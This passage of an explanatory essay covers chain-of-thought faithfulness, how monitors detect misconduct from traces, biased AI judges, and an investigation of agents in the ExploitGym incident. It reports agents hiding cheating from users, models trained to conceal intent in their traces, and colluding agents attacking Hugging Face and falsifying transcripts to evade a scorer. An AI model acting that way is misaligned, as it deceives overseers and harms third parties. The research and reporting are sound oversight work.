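The wording of a question can affect how much a model discloses. The fine-tuned model disclosed least when the researchers asked about harm, partly because booking an expensive flight isn't obviously harmful. Nearly all the cheating agents in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* recognised that the test conflicted with the specification, but only 34% described what they were doing as a hack, hardcoding or cheating. An agent that didn't describe it that way might honestly answer no to "Did you cheat?" and yes to "Does your code do anything that the specification doesn't allow?" Similarly, Colin would learn more by asking Ruth which newcomers she had turned away, and what she had said to them, than by asking whether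 she had been unkind to anyone this week.

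## Does a model's written reasoning show why it acted?

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer or action. Nearly all the agents that cheated at programming tasks recognised the problem in their reasoning traces, but many of their final reports left it out. Someone who read the traces would have learned more than the user did.

A model's reasoning trace can affect its answer, because the model computes each word of the answer from all the text before it, including the trace. An explanation written after the answer comes too late to affect it. Ericsson and Simon similarly trusted what people say while thinking aloud during a task more than their accounts of what caused their actions.

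A model may need its written reasoning to do hard tasks. A language model produces each word, or piece of a word, by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers. In the usual design, a late layer's result can reach an earlier layer only as written text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the written reasoning. People can usually understand this reasoning because models learn from human writing.

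Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model needing to write out its reasoning and merely tending to. On an easy task, a model may write down steps it could have done internally, and further training could remove this tendency. Even on a hard task, the written reasoning may leave out some of the steps that mattered.

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. The answer depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and hardly at all in others.

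### The hint test

A trace is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. Nobody can yet read that process directly, so researchers add something that could influence the answer and check whether the trace mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 and found, for example, that an expert's supposed opinion could sway a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning.

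Suppose a model answers B to a question with four options. The researcher asks again in a new conversation, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model still answers B, the hint had no visible effect, so the trial doesn't test faithfulness. If it switches to D, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful trace (the model's written reasoning) would mention the professor. The mention rate is the share of switched answers whose traces mention the professor.

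This is similar to Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment, except that a researcher can give the same model both versions of a question without it retaining the first. Smith and Miller's objection still applies because the model receives only one version at a time.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether models mention, in their written reasoning, the hints that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

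Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on twelve models that anyone can download, using 498 questions on academic subjects. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and the models switched to it 10,276 times in response to the five hints given in words. A language model judged whether each trace had relied on the hint and found that 69.7% had, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference to the rate.

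| What the hint told the model | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag gave this as the correct answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

Models mentioned social pressure least often and apparent rule-breaking most often. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Written reasoning therefore seems fairly useful for detecting blatant misconduct but less useful for detecting sycophancy, since models often defer to a professor without mentioning it in their reasoning.

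The percentages are unreliable. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Chen's. He suggests as explanations that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. His second method, a search for key phrases followed by judgments from three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models under this method and seventh under the original judge. For the professor hint, the two methods gave 97.3% and 53.9%.

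In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young argues that such disagreements are a reason not to treat faithfulness as an objective property of a model that a single score can capture. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as acknowledging the hint. A search for "professor" counts a trace that mentions the professor in passing, whereas a stricter judge counts it only if it shows that the answer depended on him. Young also asked each question only once without a hint. Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so the hint may not have caused some of the switches, in which case the trace had no influence to mention.

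### What an unmentioned hint means

A trace that leaves out the hint could be a false account of the model's reasoning or only a partial one. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses the two. A model's computation consists of a vast number of simultaneous operations, and any account in ordinary sentences has to leave most of them out.

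In tests of three small models, at least 80% of the traces behind switched answers didn't mention the hint. Replacing these traces with an ellipsis changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. In those cases, at least, the trace had contributed to the answer even though it didn't mention the hint. A further analysis showed that traces that didn't mention the hint could still carry part of its influence.

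Zaman and Srivastava also generated many traces for the same question. The chance that at least one of sixteen traces mentioned the professor hint was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. They take this as a sign that the omissions come from compression. But a model that mentioned the hint in 13% of its traces would have about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in sixteen, and someone checking a model's work normally has one trace to read. For hints given as data tags or visual marks, generating more traces hardly increased the chance of a mention.

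*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* offers another explanation: the steps in a trace mostly serve to reach an answer, and mentioning the hint often doesn't help with that. The hint may still nudge the reasoning, perhaps by making one option look more promising at each step. This resembles Newell and Shanks's account of the shoppers who honestly denied choosing stockings by position. The model could have used every step it wrote, and a reader would still not learn from the trace why it chose D over B.

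That is a serious gap for a doctor who wants to know why a system recommended a drug. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought, and 38% of the medical ones, also treated them as a way to interpret models. Doing so assumes that a model's written reasoning shows why it acted, which the hint test gives good reason to doubt.

### Detecting misconduct from an incomplete trace

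Suppose Ruth wrote on her notepad on Tuesday afternoon, "Deadline six. He's stuck on the VAT. Boss in till seven?" Colin would learn from the note that she had the head of department in mind, which she might never have told him, even though the note doesn't state her motive and leaves out most of what she was thinking.

Researchers call the corresponding quality of AI systems monitorability. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI define it as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions. The monitor is usually another language model that reads the trace. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) sorts these properties into three types: influence (why the model gave an answer), process (for instance, whether it used a certain theorem) and outcome (whether its output has some feature, such as a security flaw).

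A test of influence extends the hint test. As *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes it, researchers change something in the agent's input, measure whether its behaviour responds, and then measure whether a monitor can infer the change from the reasoning. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan and colleagues released most of OpenAI's test data and the code for its main score, called g-mean². In its basic form, the score is

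g-mean² = (share of real cases the monitor flags) × (share of innocent cases it passes).

A perfect monitor scores 1. A monitor that flags every case scores 0 because it passes no innocent ones, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores .25.

The best evidence that incomplete traces can be useful comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. A correct answer therefore almost certainly came from the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, while others required a calculation or had to be worked out from an exchange of emails.

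When models could not use the clue without written reasoning, they nearly always either stated in their traces that they were using it or wrote out the main steps of working it out. METR found three possible exceptions in 21,272 runs. Under a stricter standard, which required models to admit using the clue, they were not reliably faithful even when the clue was complicated.

METR then asked another model, OpenAI's o3, to detect clue use from the question, trace and answer, without showing it the clue. It flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. These rates give a g-mean² of about .96 and a likelihood ratio of 26 for a flag. If only one run in 100 used a clue, though, about four out of five flags would be false alarms.

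Two features of the design may have made detection easier. METR had to write an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues regularly, and this prompt may also have made them mention the clues more. The runs with a clue also used problems that were too hard for the model, while the comparison runs used problems it could sometimes solve, so the detector could have identified some of the runs with a clue just by recognising a hard problem.

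In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot and Hao (2026) tested eleven models from six families, repeating an earlier experiment on Gemini models. All eleven sometimes followed a simple hint without mentioning it. They did this 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose the same answer without a hint, with GPT-5.5 showing the largest difference. When the hint required a calculation, the difference was never more than 5 points. Some models may have failed to work out these more complicated hints, in which case the result is weak evidence about their candour.

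Which tasks require written reasoning also depends on the model. Most of the eleven models needed a written trace to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could do it without one. A developer that relies on a task being too hard to do without written reasoning would have to recheck that for each new model.

Faithfulness and monitorability can each occur without the other. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied three models in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. On questions about security flaws in software, they found internal activity that represented the relevant information and influenced the answer, but a monitor reading the models' written reasoning did no better than always giving the most common verdict. On factual questions with a hint from an authority, a monitor could tell which answers had changed, even though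 seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

Google DeepMind has tried a simpler check that doesn't require planting anything. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate traces for legibility (whether a person could follow them) and coverage (whether they contained all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). Several leading models scored highly on difficult tasks. But a trace could contain a complete, readable argument for an answer the model had really taken from a hint. The researchers say the check measures ordinary traces and can't replace tests against a model that is trying to evade a monitor.

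### Traces written for an audience

Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. The written reasoning then matters only if it helps the model reach those answers, so it may reveal a plan to cheat that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. If the training also rewards or penalises the reasoning itself, the model in effect writes it partly for the grader.

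In a 2025 experiment at OpenAI, Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised a model when its reasoning trace revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still often cheated, but its traces no longer revealed the intention.

Some invented figures show how this affects the value of a clean trace as evidence. Suppose an agent cheats in 10% of its runs, its traces reveal the cheating in 80% of those runs, and 1% of innocent traces look guilty. A clean trace then lowers the probability of cheating from 10% to about 2%. If training cuts that 80% to 10%, a clean trace lowers the probability only to about 9%. The traces would look much better after the training but would be nearly useless as evidence of honesty.

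Training can also affect the trace indirectly. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same internal machinery writes the trace and the answer, so training a model to give pleasant answers may make its traces more pleasant too. Rewarding short traces is also risky because, as *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) explains, a trace can lose information a monitor needs while keeping everything the model needs to finish the task. The paper also reports a training method that substantially restored monitorability in models that had lost it, without feedback from a monitor. If the method works on the largest models, some of this damage may be reversible.

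OpenAI's policy is to avoid grading traces during this kind of training, much as it scored confessions separately from the work, but it has sometimes graded them by accident. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, it reported no clear reduction in the monitorability of the affected models but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a reviewer for Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, wrote that OpenAI's investigation had removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about releasing the models.

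Keeping graders away from the trace would not help if a model could shape the trace for other reasons. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated models' limited control over their traces as reassuring. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model's traces were less informative to monitors than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

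New designs could make traces less necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's use of looped Transformers in Astra had alarmed several safety experts. A looped model passes text through the same layers more than once, so it can do more computation before it writes anything. The experts feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer see a model's reasoning steps at all, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard. This seems sensible, because a company that gives up a more efficient design to keep its traces readable is at a disadvantage if its competitors don't do the same.

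### Summaries in place of traces

Most users never see the raw reasoning trace. OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini models and Anthropic's recent Claude models show a summary instead. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it cited user experience, competition and the option of monitoring the raw traces as its reasons for hiding them.

The monitoring argument has some merit. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that users who could read traces might notice and report problems. But a company whose customers read every trace would be under pressure to train the traces to look safe, to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits, and that training could make the traces unreliable for monitoring. They don't recommend for or against showing users the traces.

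A reasoning trace leaves out some of what influenced the model, and a summary leaves out some of the trace. If an influence appears in the trace 70% of the time and the summary keeps 80% of those mentions, the reader learns of it only 56% of the time. The 80% is invented, and the real figure could vary a good deal with the subject. A summariser meant to be brief and useful might well drop a passing remark about a grader, even though an auditor would care about that remark most.

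Young measured a related loss by searching traces and final answers for key phrases. About 87.5% of the traces referred to the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that answers to multiple-choice questions are short and nobody asked the models how they reached them. Either way, a user who saw only GPT-OSS-120B's answers would not have learned that the hint affected them.

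These figures can't show how much a summary would lose, because final answers are not summaries. A developer could find out by running the same monitor on the raw traces and on the summaries, then comparing how much misconduct it caught in each. Outsiders usually can't, because they have only the summaries. When they run the hint test on the newest commercial models, they can't tell whether a hint missing from the summary was also missing from the trace.

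## How far can one AI system's account of another be trusted?

The record of one AI agent's work can run to millions of words, so the people responsible for the agent often use another language model to read it and report what happened. That model is an informant on the agent, as Colin is on Ruth. It has one advantage over Colin, because it can read the agent's reasoning trace as well as its actions. But it can misdescribe what it reads, and researchers have measured some of language models' faults on simpler tasks, such as summarising documents and marking other models' answers.

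### Summaries that leave out the conditions

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions that had become broader. A summary might drop a quantity, so that a finding about some patients became a claim about patients in general. It might change "the drug reduced pain" to "the drug reduces pain", or turn a finding into a recommendation. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the summaries went further than the texts, not whether the scientists' own conclusions were justified.

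In one test, the models summarised 100 medical journal abstracts, 20 of which already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries contained one.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse, so an investigator can't assume that telling a model to be careful will produce a careful summary. Setting randomness to zero worked better, cutting the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

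Peters and Chin-Yee also looked at 100 medical articles that human experts had summarized for doctors. The experts' summaries contained broad conclusions about as often as the articles did, but the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

The models in this study are now old, and a scientific abstract is very different from a record of an agent's conduct. Some of the changes were also harmless, since "the drug reduces pain" may be true. But this fault would be especially damaging in a report on a disposition, where "the agent skips its tests when no reviewer is present" could become "the agent skips its tests".

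### Judges that favour their own answers

Developers also use language models as judges, to score or rank the work of other models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) notes that such judges can prefer an answer because of its place in the order, its length or its tone. In an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, long answers still scored highly when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

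Many judges also seem to prefer their own answers, but this is hard to measure because, as *Play Favorites* (2025) points out, a judge may give its own answers high scores because they are better than the other models' answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's score for its own answer with a more trusted judgement of the same answer.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used other models for the comparison. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, each answered 620 clinical questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

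self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model.

First place is rank 1, so a positive number means that a model placed its own answer higher than the others did. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places, including some models whose answers were among the weakest. They cannot all have been right, because the average place among eight answers has to be 4.5, and a self-preference of 1.22 implies that the models gave their own answers an average place of about 3.4.

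The bias became slightly weaker when the researchers revealed which model had written each answer, so a preference for certain names can't explain it. More likely, a model judges answers by the same standards it uses to write them. If those standards favor listing every possible side effect, the model will write such lists and reward other answers that contain them.

If this explanation is right, a judge should also favour models similar to itself, and there is weak evidence that this happens. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), judges built on the Qwen models favoured one another in nine of 12 pairings. If each pairing were a coin toss, nine or more would come out that way about 7% of the time. Bias also varies a good deal between judges. *UDA* (2025) found that some judges rated their own answers much lower than other judges did, so an investigator would have to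 measure the bias of the particular judge.

None of these experiments tested whether a model excuses misconduct by a similar model, but they give a reason to expect that a model will find reasoning like its own persuasive.

### Too much to read

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. This was impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

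OpenAI allowed two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning.

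Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of a word). Even if they averaged only one million, a person reading at normal speed would need about 30 years of full-time work to finish them. The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the others ran on an unreleased OpenAI model. The investigators were thus relying on one of the models involved in the attack to help explain it.

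For each kind of behaviour the investigators were interested in, GPT-5.6 Sol went through all the transcripts, picked out the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, then wrote up its conclusions. These agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to read all of that either. Much of what they learned had therefore been selected and condensed at least twice. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* quotes Greenblatt semi-jokingly calling the work a "slop-vestigation", from "slop", slang for careless AI-generated text.

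### What the attackers wanted

The agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to find information about the automatic scorer, not to steal the answers to their tasks. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, and they spent days trying to get past this check. Cotra told Axios that they were like students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage so they can swap it out. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI ran no such check on the transcripts.

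To find out how common this motive was, the investigators had analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for new arrivals. The analysis agents tagged every reason for joining they detected.

| Reason detected | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
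| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Agents received between three and four tags on average, and at least 86 of the 100 must have received both of the top two. The table therefore can't show which reason mattered most to an agent. A separate classification by primary motive put about 60% of the agents under the scorer and about 30% under solutions or other attempts. Wijk and colleagues thought these two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want the record of another attempt to see how the scorer had treated it. They had no time to check the tags carefully.

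Some of the figures could survive many tagging mistakes. If p is the true share of agents with a motive, h is the share of those agents that receive the tag, and f is the share of the others that receive it wrongly, then

share tagged = hp + f(1 − p).

Suppose only half the agents wanted information about the scorer. To reach 97%, the analysis agents would have had to tag all of that half and 94% of the rest. Occasional mistakes would not produce that many false tags, but an analysis agent that had already decided what the attack was about might tag nearly every agent.

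The 21% figure for helping other agents is much less reliable. Nobody measured how often the analysis agents misidentified this motive. As a hypothetical example, if they recognised it in only half the agents that had it and wrongly tagged 5% of the others, the true share would be about 36%.

A tag also records only what an agent wrote in its reasoning, which may leave out something that influenced the agent. The agents' actions are better evidence for the scorer motive. They kept going when they already had a way to produce the flag, which makes more sense if they were worried about the scorer than if they only wanted the flag.

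### Errors the investigators caught

Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it wrote that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other attackers had approved it.

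An analysis agent that reads a million tokens of another agent's reasoning still has only that agent's account. This is a serious fault when the question is about motive, because the analysis agent may repeat the other agent's justification instead of describing its behavior as an outsider would. A husband asked to describe his wife would make the same mistake if he simply repeated her view of herself.

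Other errors were simpler. One analysis agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Another left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. When they asked an agent to search all the transcripts for anything interesting, many of its claims were wrong.

The results also depended on how the investigators worded the question. Many of the attackers considered falsifying their transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them. A strict search found clear interest in this among at least 20% of the agents, while looser searches that included some other kinds of tampering put the figure at about 50%.

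Some attackers succeeded, and at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained false records of what an agent had done. An early search for deception missed all of these, and a later search designed to find them still missed some. The investigators found only small tests that were easy to recognise, but they could not rule out larger or subtler falsifications. The agents showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning, so the evidence about their motives is probably more reliable than the evidence about their actions.

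These failures are harder to catch when a finding is negative. If GPT-5.6 Sol reports that an agent planned to deceive someone, it can point to the passage, which a person can read in a minute. If it reports finding no such plan, a person would have to read everything to check. GPT-5.6 Sol could also have misled the investigators deliberately. They noticed no sign of that, but Cotra told Axios that there was no way to be sure.

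The investigation was also limited because OpenAI had shut down the unreleased model after the incident and said that even its own researchers could not use it. The investigators could read the writing of about 95% of the attackers, but they could not question the model or see what it would do in a different situation.

### Who controlled the investigation

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, including one it had asked them to add. The agreement excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how their training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI also supplied the data, could remove any non-public information from the published report, and gave feedback on its emphasis and tone. The investigators took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free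 access to OpenAI's model.

Critics argued that such an investigation should not be called independent, because investigators who offend OpenAI could lose access to future incidents. Managers face a similar pressure when they appraise people they have to keep working with.

Wijk and colleagues had disclosed these terms themselves. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where their report said so. They also admitted that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but said they stood by their substantive claims.

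The investigators also credited OpenAI with inviting them back twice and giving them more data. They discovered the falsified records only after receiving these extra transcripts. OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, and later estimated that they contained about 30% of the agents' activity related to the attack. The final set came from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To test it, the investigators took 100 messages at random and traced 99 of them to an agent in the set.

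The investigators' admission about their own incentives is believable because it does not benefit them. Their statement about redactions reasonably answers the worry that OpenAI removed important findings. It does not answer the objection about scope, because redactions can only remove findings that the investigators were free to look for. The excluded questions mattered most for judging the agents' dispositions.

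OpenAI would presumably have preferred a milder account of its agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol tended to give one. Both biases would make problems look smaller, so the damaging findings deserve more trust than the reassuring ones.

### Which claims about motive the records support

The attackers' messages, reasoning and earlier projects strongly support the claim that, as a group, they were trying to get past the scorer. The 60% and 30% figures for primary motives are much less reliable, because they come from an unchecked classification that had to separate two overlapping aims.

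There is also good evidence that many agents knew the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and did not take part. The investigators based this finding on only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it is uncertain how common such knowledge was. An agent can also know that an act is wrong without doing it for that reason. Like Knobe's chairman, the agents that took part seem to have accepted the harm while pursuing another goal.

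The claim that agents wanted to help one another has better support than its 21 tags suggest. Agents shared discoveries that were no use for their own tasks, and some volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs. However, many of the volunteers had little time left or believed the scorer would fail them anyway, so they were giving up less than it seems. One reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". An OpenAI researcher also said that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some settings. When an agent took a risk because another agent told it to, it may have thought it was being given an instruction, and the records often don't show whether it acted for that reason or because it wanted to help.

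The records only weakly support the claim that agents rarely tried to deceive people. GPT-5.6 Sol found few clear cases, and most of the agents' stated plans for falsifying records concerned the automatic scorer. But GPT-5.6 Sol had already played down one deception, so it may have missed or played down others. The search for agents that considered warning a human found between three and six, none of which sent a warning. It could have missed others that considered it briefly, but an agent that sent a warning would have been easier to notice.

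Finally, the records do not show what the agents would do elsewhere. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. If 533 different people had behaved so alike, the obvious explanation would be the pressure of the situation. But almost all these agents were copies of one model, so the explanation could equally be a shared disposition. Telling the two explanations apart would require giving the same model a task it could solve, or one with no scorer, and seeing whether it still behaved this way.

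## When does agreement between sources confirm an account?

Agreement between sources can make an account more credible, but how much depends on how the sources formed their opinions. Suppose Colin and four other colleagues all call Ruth dependable. If each of them worked with her on a different project, their agreement draws on five separate sets of experience. If the other four are repeating what Colin told them, all five opinions rest on his experience alone.

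Suppose five colleagues call Ruth dependable, and each would be twice as likely to say so if she were dependable as if she weren't. If they err independently, so that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely, their likelihood ratios of 2 multiply to 32, which raises the probability that she is dependable from 50% to 97%. If four of them would have repeated whatever the fifth, Colin, said, the combined ratio is 2 and the probability rises only to 67%.

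### How much five informants add

Psychologists usually average informants' ratings instead of multiplying ratios. Let v be the correlation between each informant's rating and the trait, and r the correlation between any two informants' ratings. The average of k informants then correlates with the trait at

v√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r).

Averaging keeps what the ratings share and cancels much of the rest. A high r lowers the formula's result because informants can share mistakes as well as the truth.

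If five informants each have a validity (v) of .4 and their errors are independent, their ratings agree only because each partly reflects the trait, so the correlation between any two ratings (r) is .4 × .4 = .16. The average of the five then has a validity of about .70. Twenty such informants would reach .89, and adding more would bring the validity as close to 1 as desired. If Ruth's reputation in the office influences everyone's rating and raises r to .6, five informants give a validity of about .49 and twenty give .51. The validity can never exceed v/√r, which is about .52, however many informants the employer adds.

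The second group would look more convincing because its members agree much more. Strong agreement makes the average reliable, but the average may measure Ruth's reputation rather than her disposition.

Weak agreement is easier to interpret because it limits how accurate informants can be. If they are equally accurate and their errors don't tend to offset each other, the validity of each can be no higher than √r, where r is the correlation between their ratings. In *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?*, Allik, Borkenau and colleagues (2015) report that different people's ratings of someone's five broad traits typically correlate at .40 or more. A correlation of .40 would limit each rating's validity to .63, or less if the raters share mistakes. Allik and colleagues also argue that agreement is necessary for accuracy, since two judges who disagree about a trait cannot both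 be right, but this is true only if both are judging the same behaviour.

### Agreeing about the right thing

Two informants may also agree for a reason unrelated to the trait. If Ruth's manager and colleagues all like her, they may all call her kind, and might call her punctual just as readily. Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed a test for this in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. A researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods, which can be two kinds of informant, and compares all the correlations. The table gives hypothetical results for a firm whose managers and staff rate many employees on kindness and diligence.

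| Correlation | If the ratings work well | If they reflect general liking |
|---|---|---|
| Managers on kindness, colleagues on kindness | .50 | .30 |
| Managers on kindness, colleagues on diligence | .10 | .28 |
| Managers on kindness, managers on diligence | .20 | .70 |

The first row tests convergent validity, which requires different methods to give similar results for the same trait. Discriminant validity requires the correlations in the first row to be clearly higher than those in the other two. In the last column, managers' and colleagues' ratings of kindness correlate at .30, but managers' ratings of kindness predict colleagues' ratings of diligence almost as well. This suggests that the two groups mostly agree about whom they like, so the correlation of .30 does little to confirm the managers' opinions about kindness.

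The .70 reflects shared method variance, a correlation that arises because the same person or the same kind of test supplied both measures. *Evaluating the validity of brief prototype‐based informant ratings of triarchic psychopathy traits* (Lowman, Patrick and colleagues, 2021) describes a study by Iyican and colleagues of couples in which the man had been violent. Each partner's ratings of the man's psychopathic traits predicted how much violence that partner reported, but not how much the other partner reported. A researcher who had questioned only one partner in each couple would have found that the ratings predicted the reports of violence, which would have looked like confirmation.

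### How much of a job rating comes from the rater

*Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) used a similar approach with two samples of 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers also rated themselves.

| Share of the variation in ratings | First sample | Second sample |
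|---|---|---|
| The individual rater's own tendencies | 62% | 53% |
| The manager's performance | 21% | 25% |
| Random error | 11% | 18% |

More than half of the variation in ratings came from differences between the raters. Even the share attributed to performance may be too high, because the researchers measured performance only by what the raters agreed on, so a reputation that reached all seven raters would count as performance.

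A share of 21% implies that a single appraisal has a validity of only about .46. Averaging several raters helps because it reduces the effect of tendencies they don't share. By the formula above, the average of seven raters in the first sample would correlate at about .8 with whatever they were jointly tracking.

Averaging ratings does not cancel a view shared by a whole group of raters, such as all of a manager's peers. Scullen and colleagues found that such views mattered little, but Hoffman, Lance and colleagues (2010), in *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All*, argued that Scullen's statistical model had probably understated them. In their analysis of two large samples, individual raters accounted for 55% of the variation in ratings, the rater's group for 22%, and performance for about 10%. If the peers' shared view were simply a mistake, these figures would limit the validity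 of their average rating to about .57, even with a hundred peers.

Bosses and peers may disagree about someone without either being mistaken. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues analysed two further samples in *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings*. In the averaged ratings, individual raters accounted for 4% to 17% of the variation, depending on the sample and the method of averaging, while the rater's group accounted for 31% to 58%. They think the most likely reason is that bosses and peers see different behaviour and interpret it from their own position. A peer may notice that Ruth never comes to the pub, while her manager notices that she works hard. They therefore recommend giving each group's average separately as well as an overall score.

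### When parents and teachers disagree

Psychologists who assess children often ask a parent, a teacher and the child about the same difficulties. In 1987, Thomas Achenbach and colleagues combined 119 studies of such reports. Two people in similar roles, such as a mother and father, agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of .60. The average was only .28 between people in different roles, such as a parent and a teacher, and .22 between children and adults. A 2015 review of 341 later studies, by Andres De Los Reyes and colleagues, again found an average of .28 across different kinds of informant. Agreement was slightly higher for visible problems such as aggression (.30) than for hidden ones such as anxiety (.25).

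A parent and a teacher can disagree about a child and both be accurate, because the child may be defiant at home and well behaved at school. The 1987 figures fit this explanation, since people who saw the child in the same setting agreed most. But the same pattern could also arise if parents talk to each other about their child until they share an opinion.

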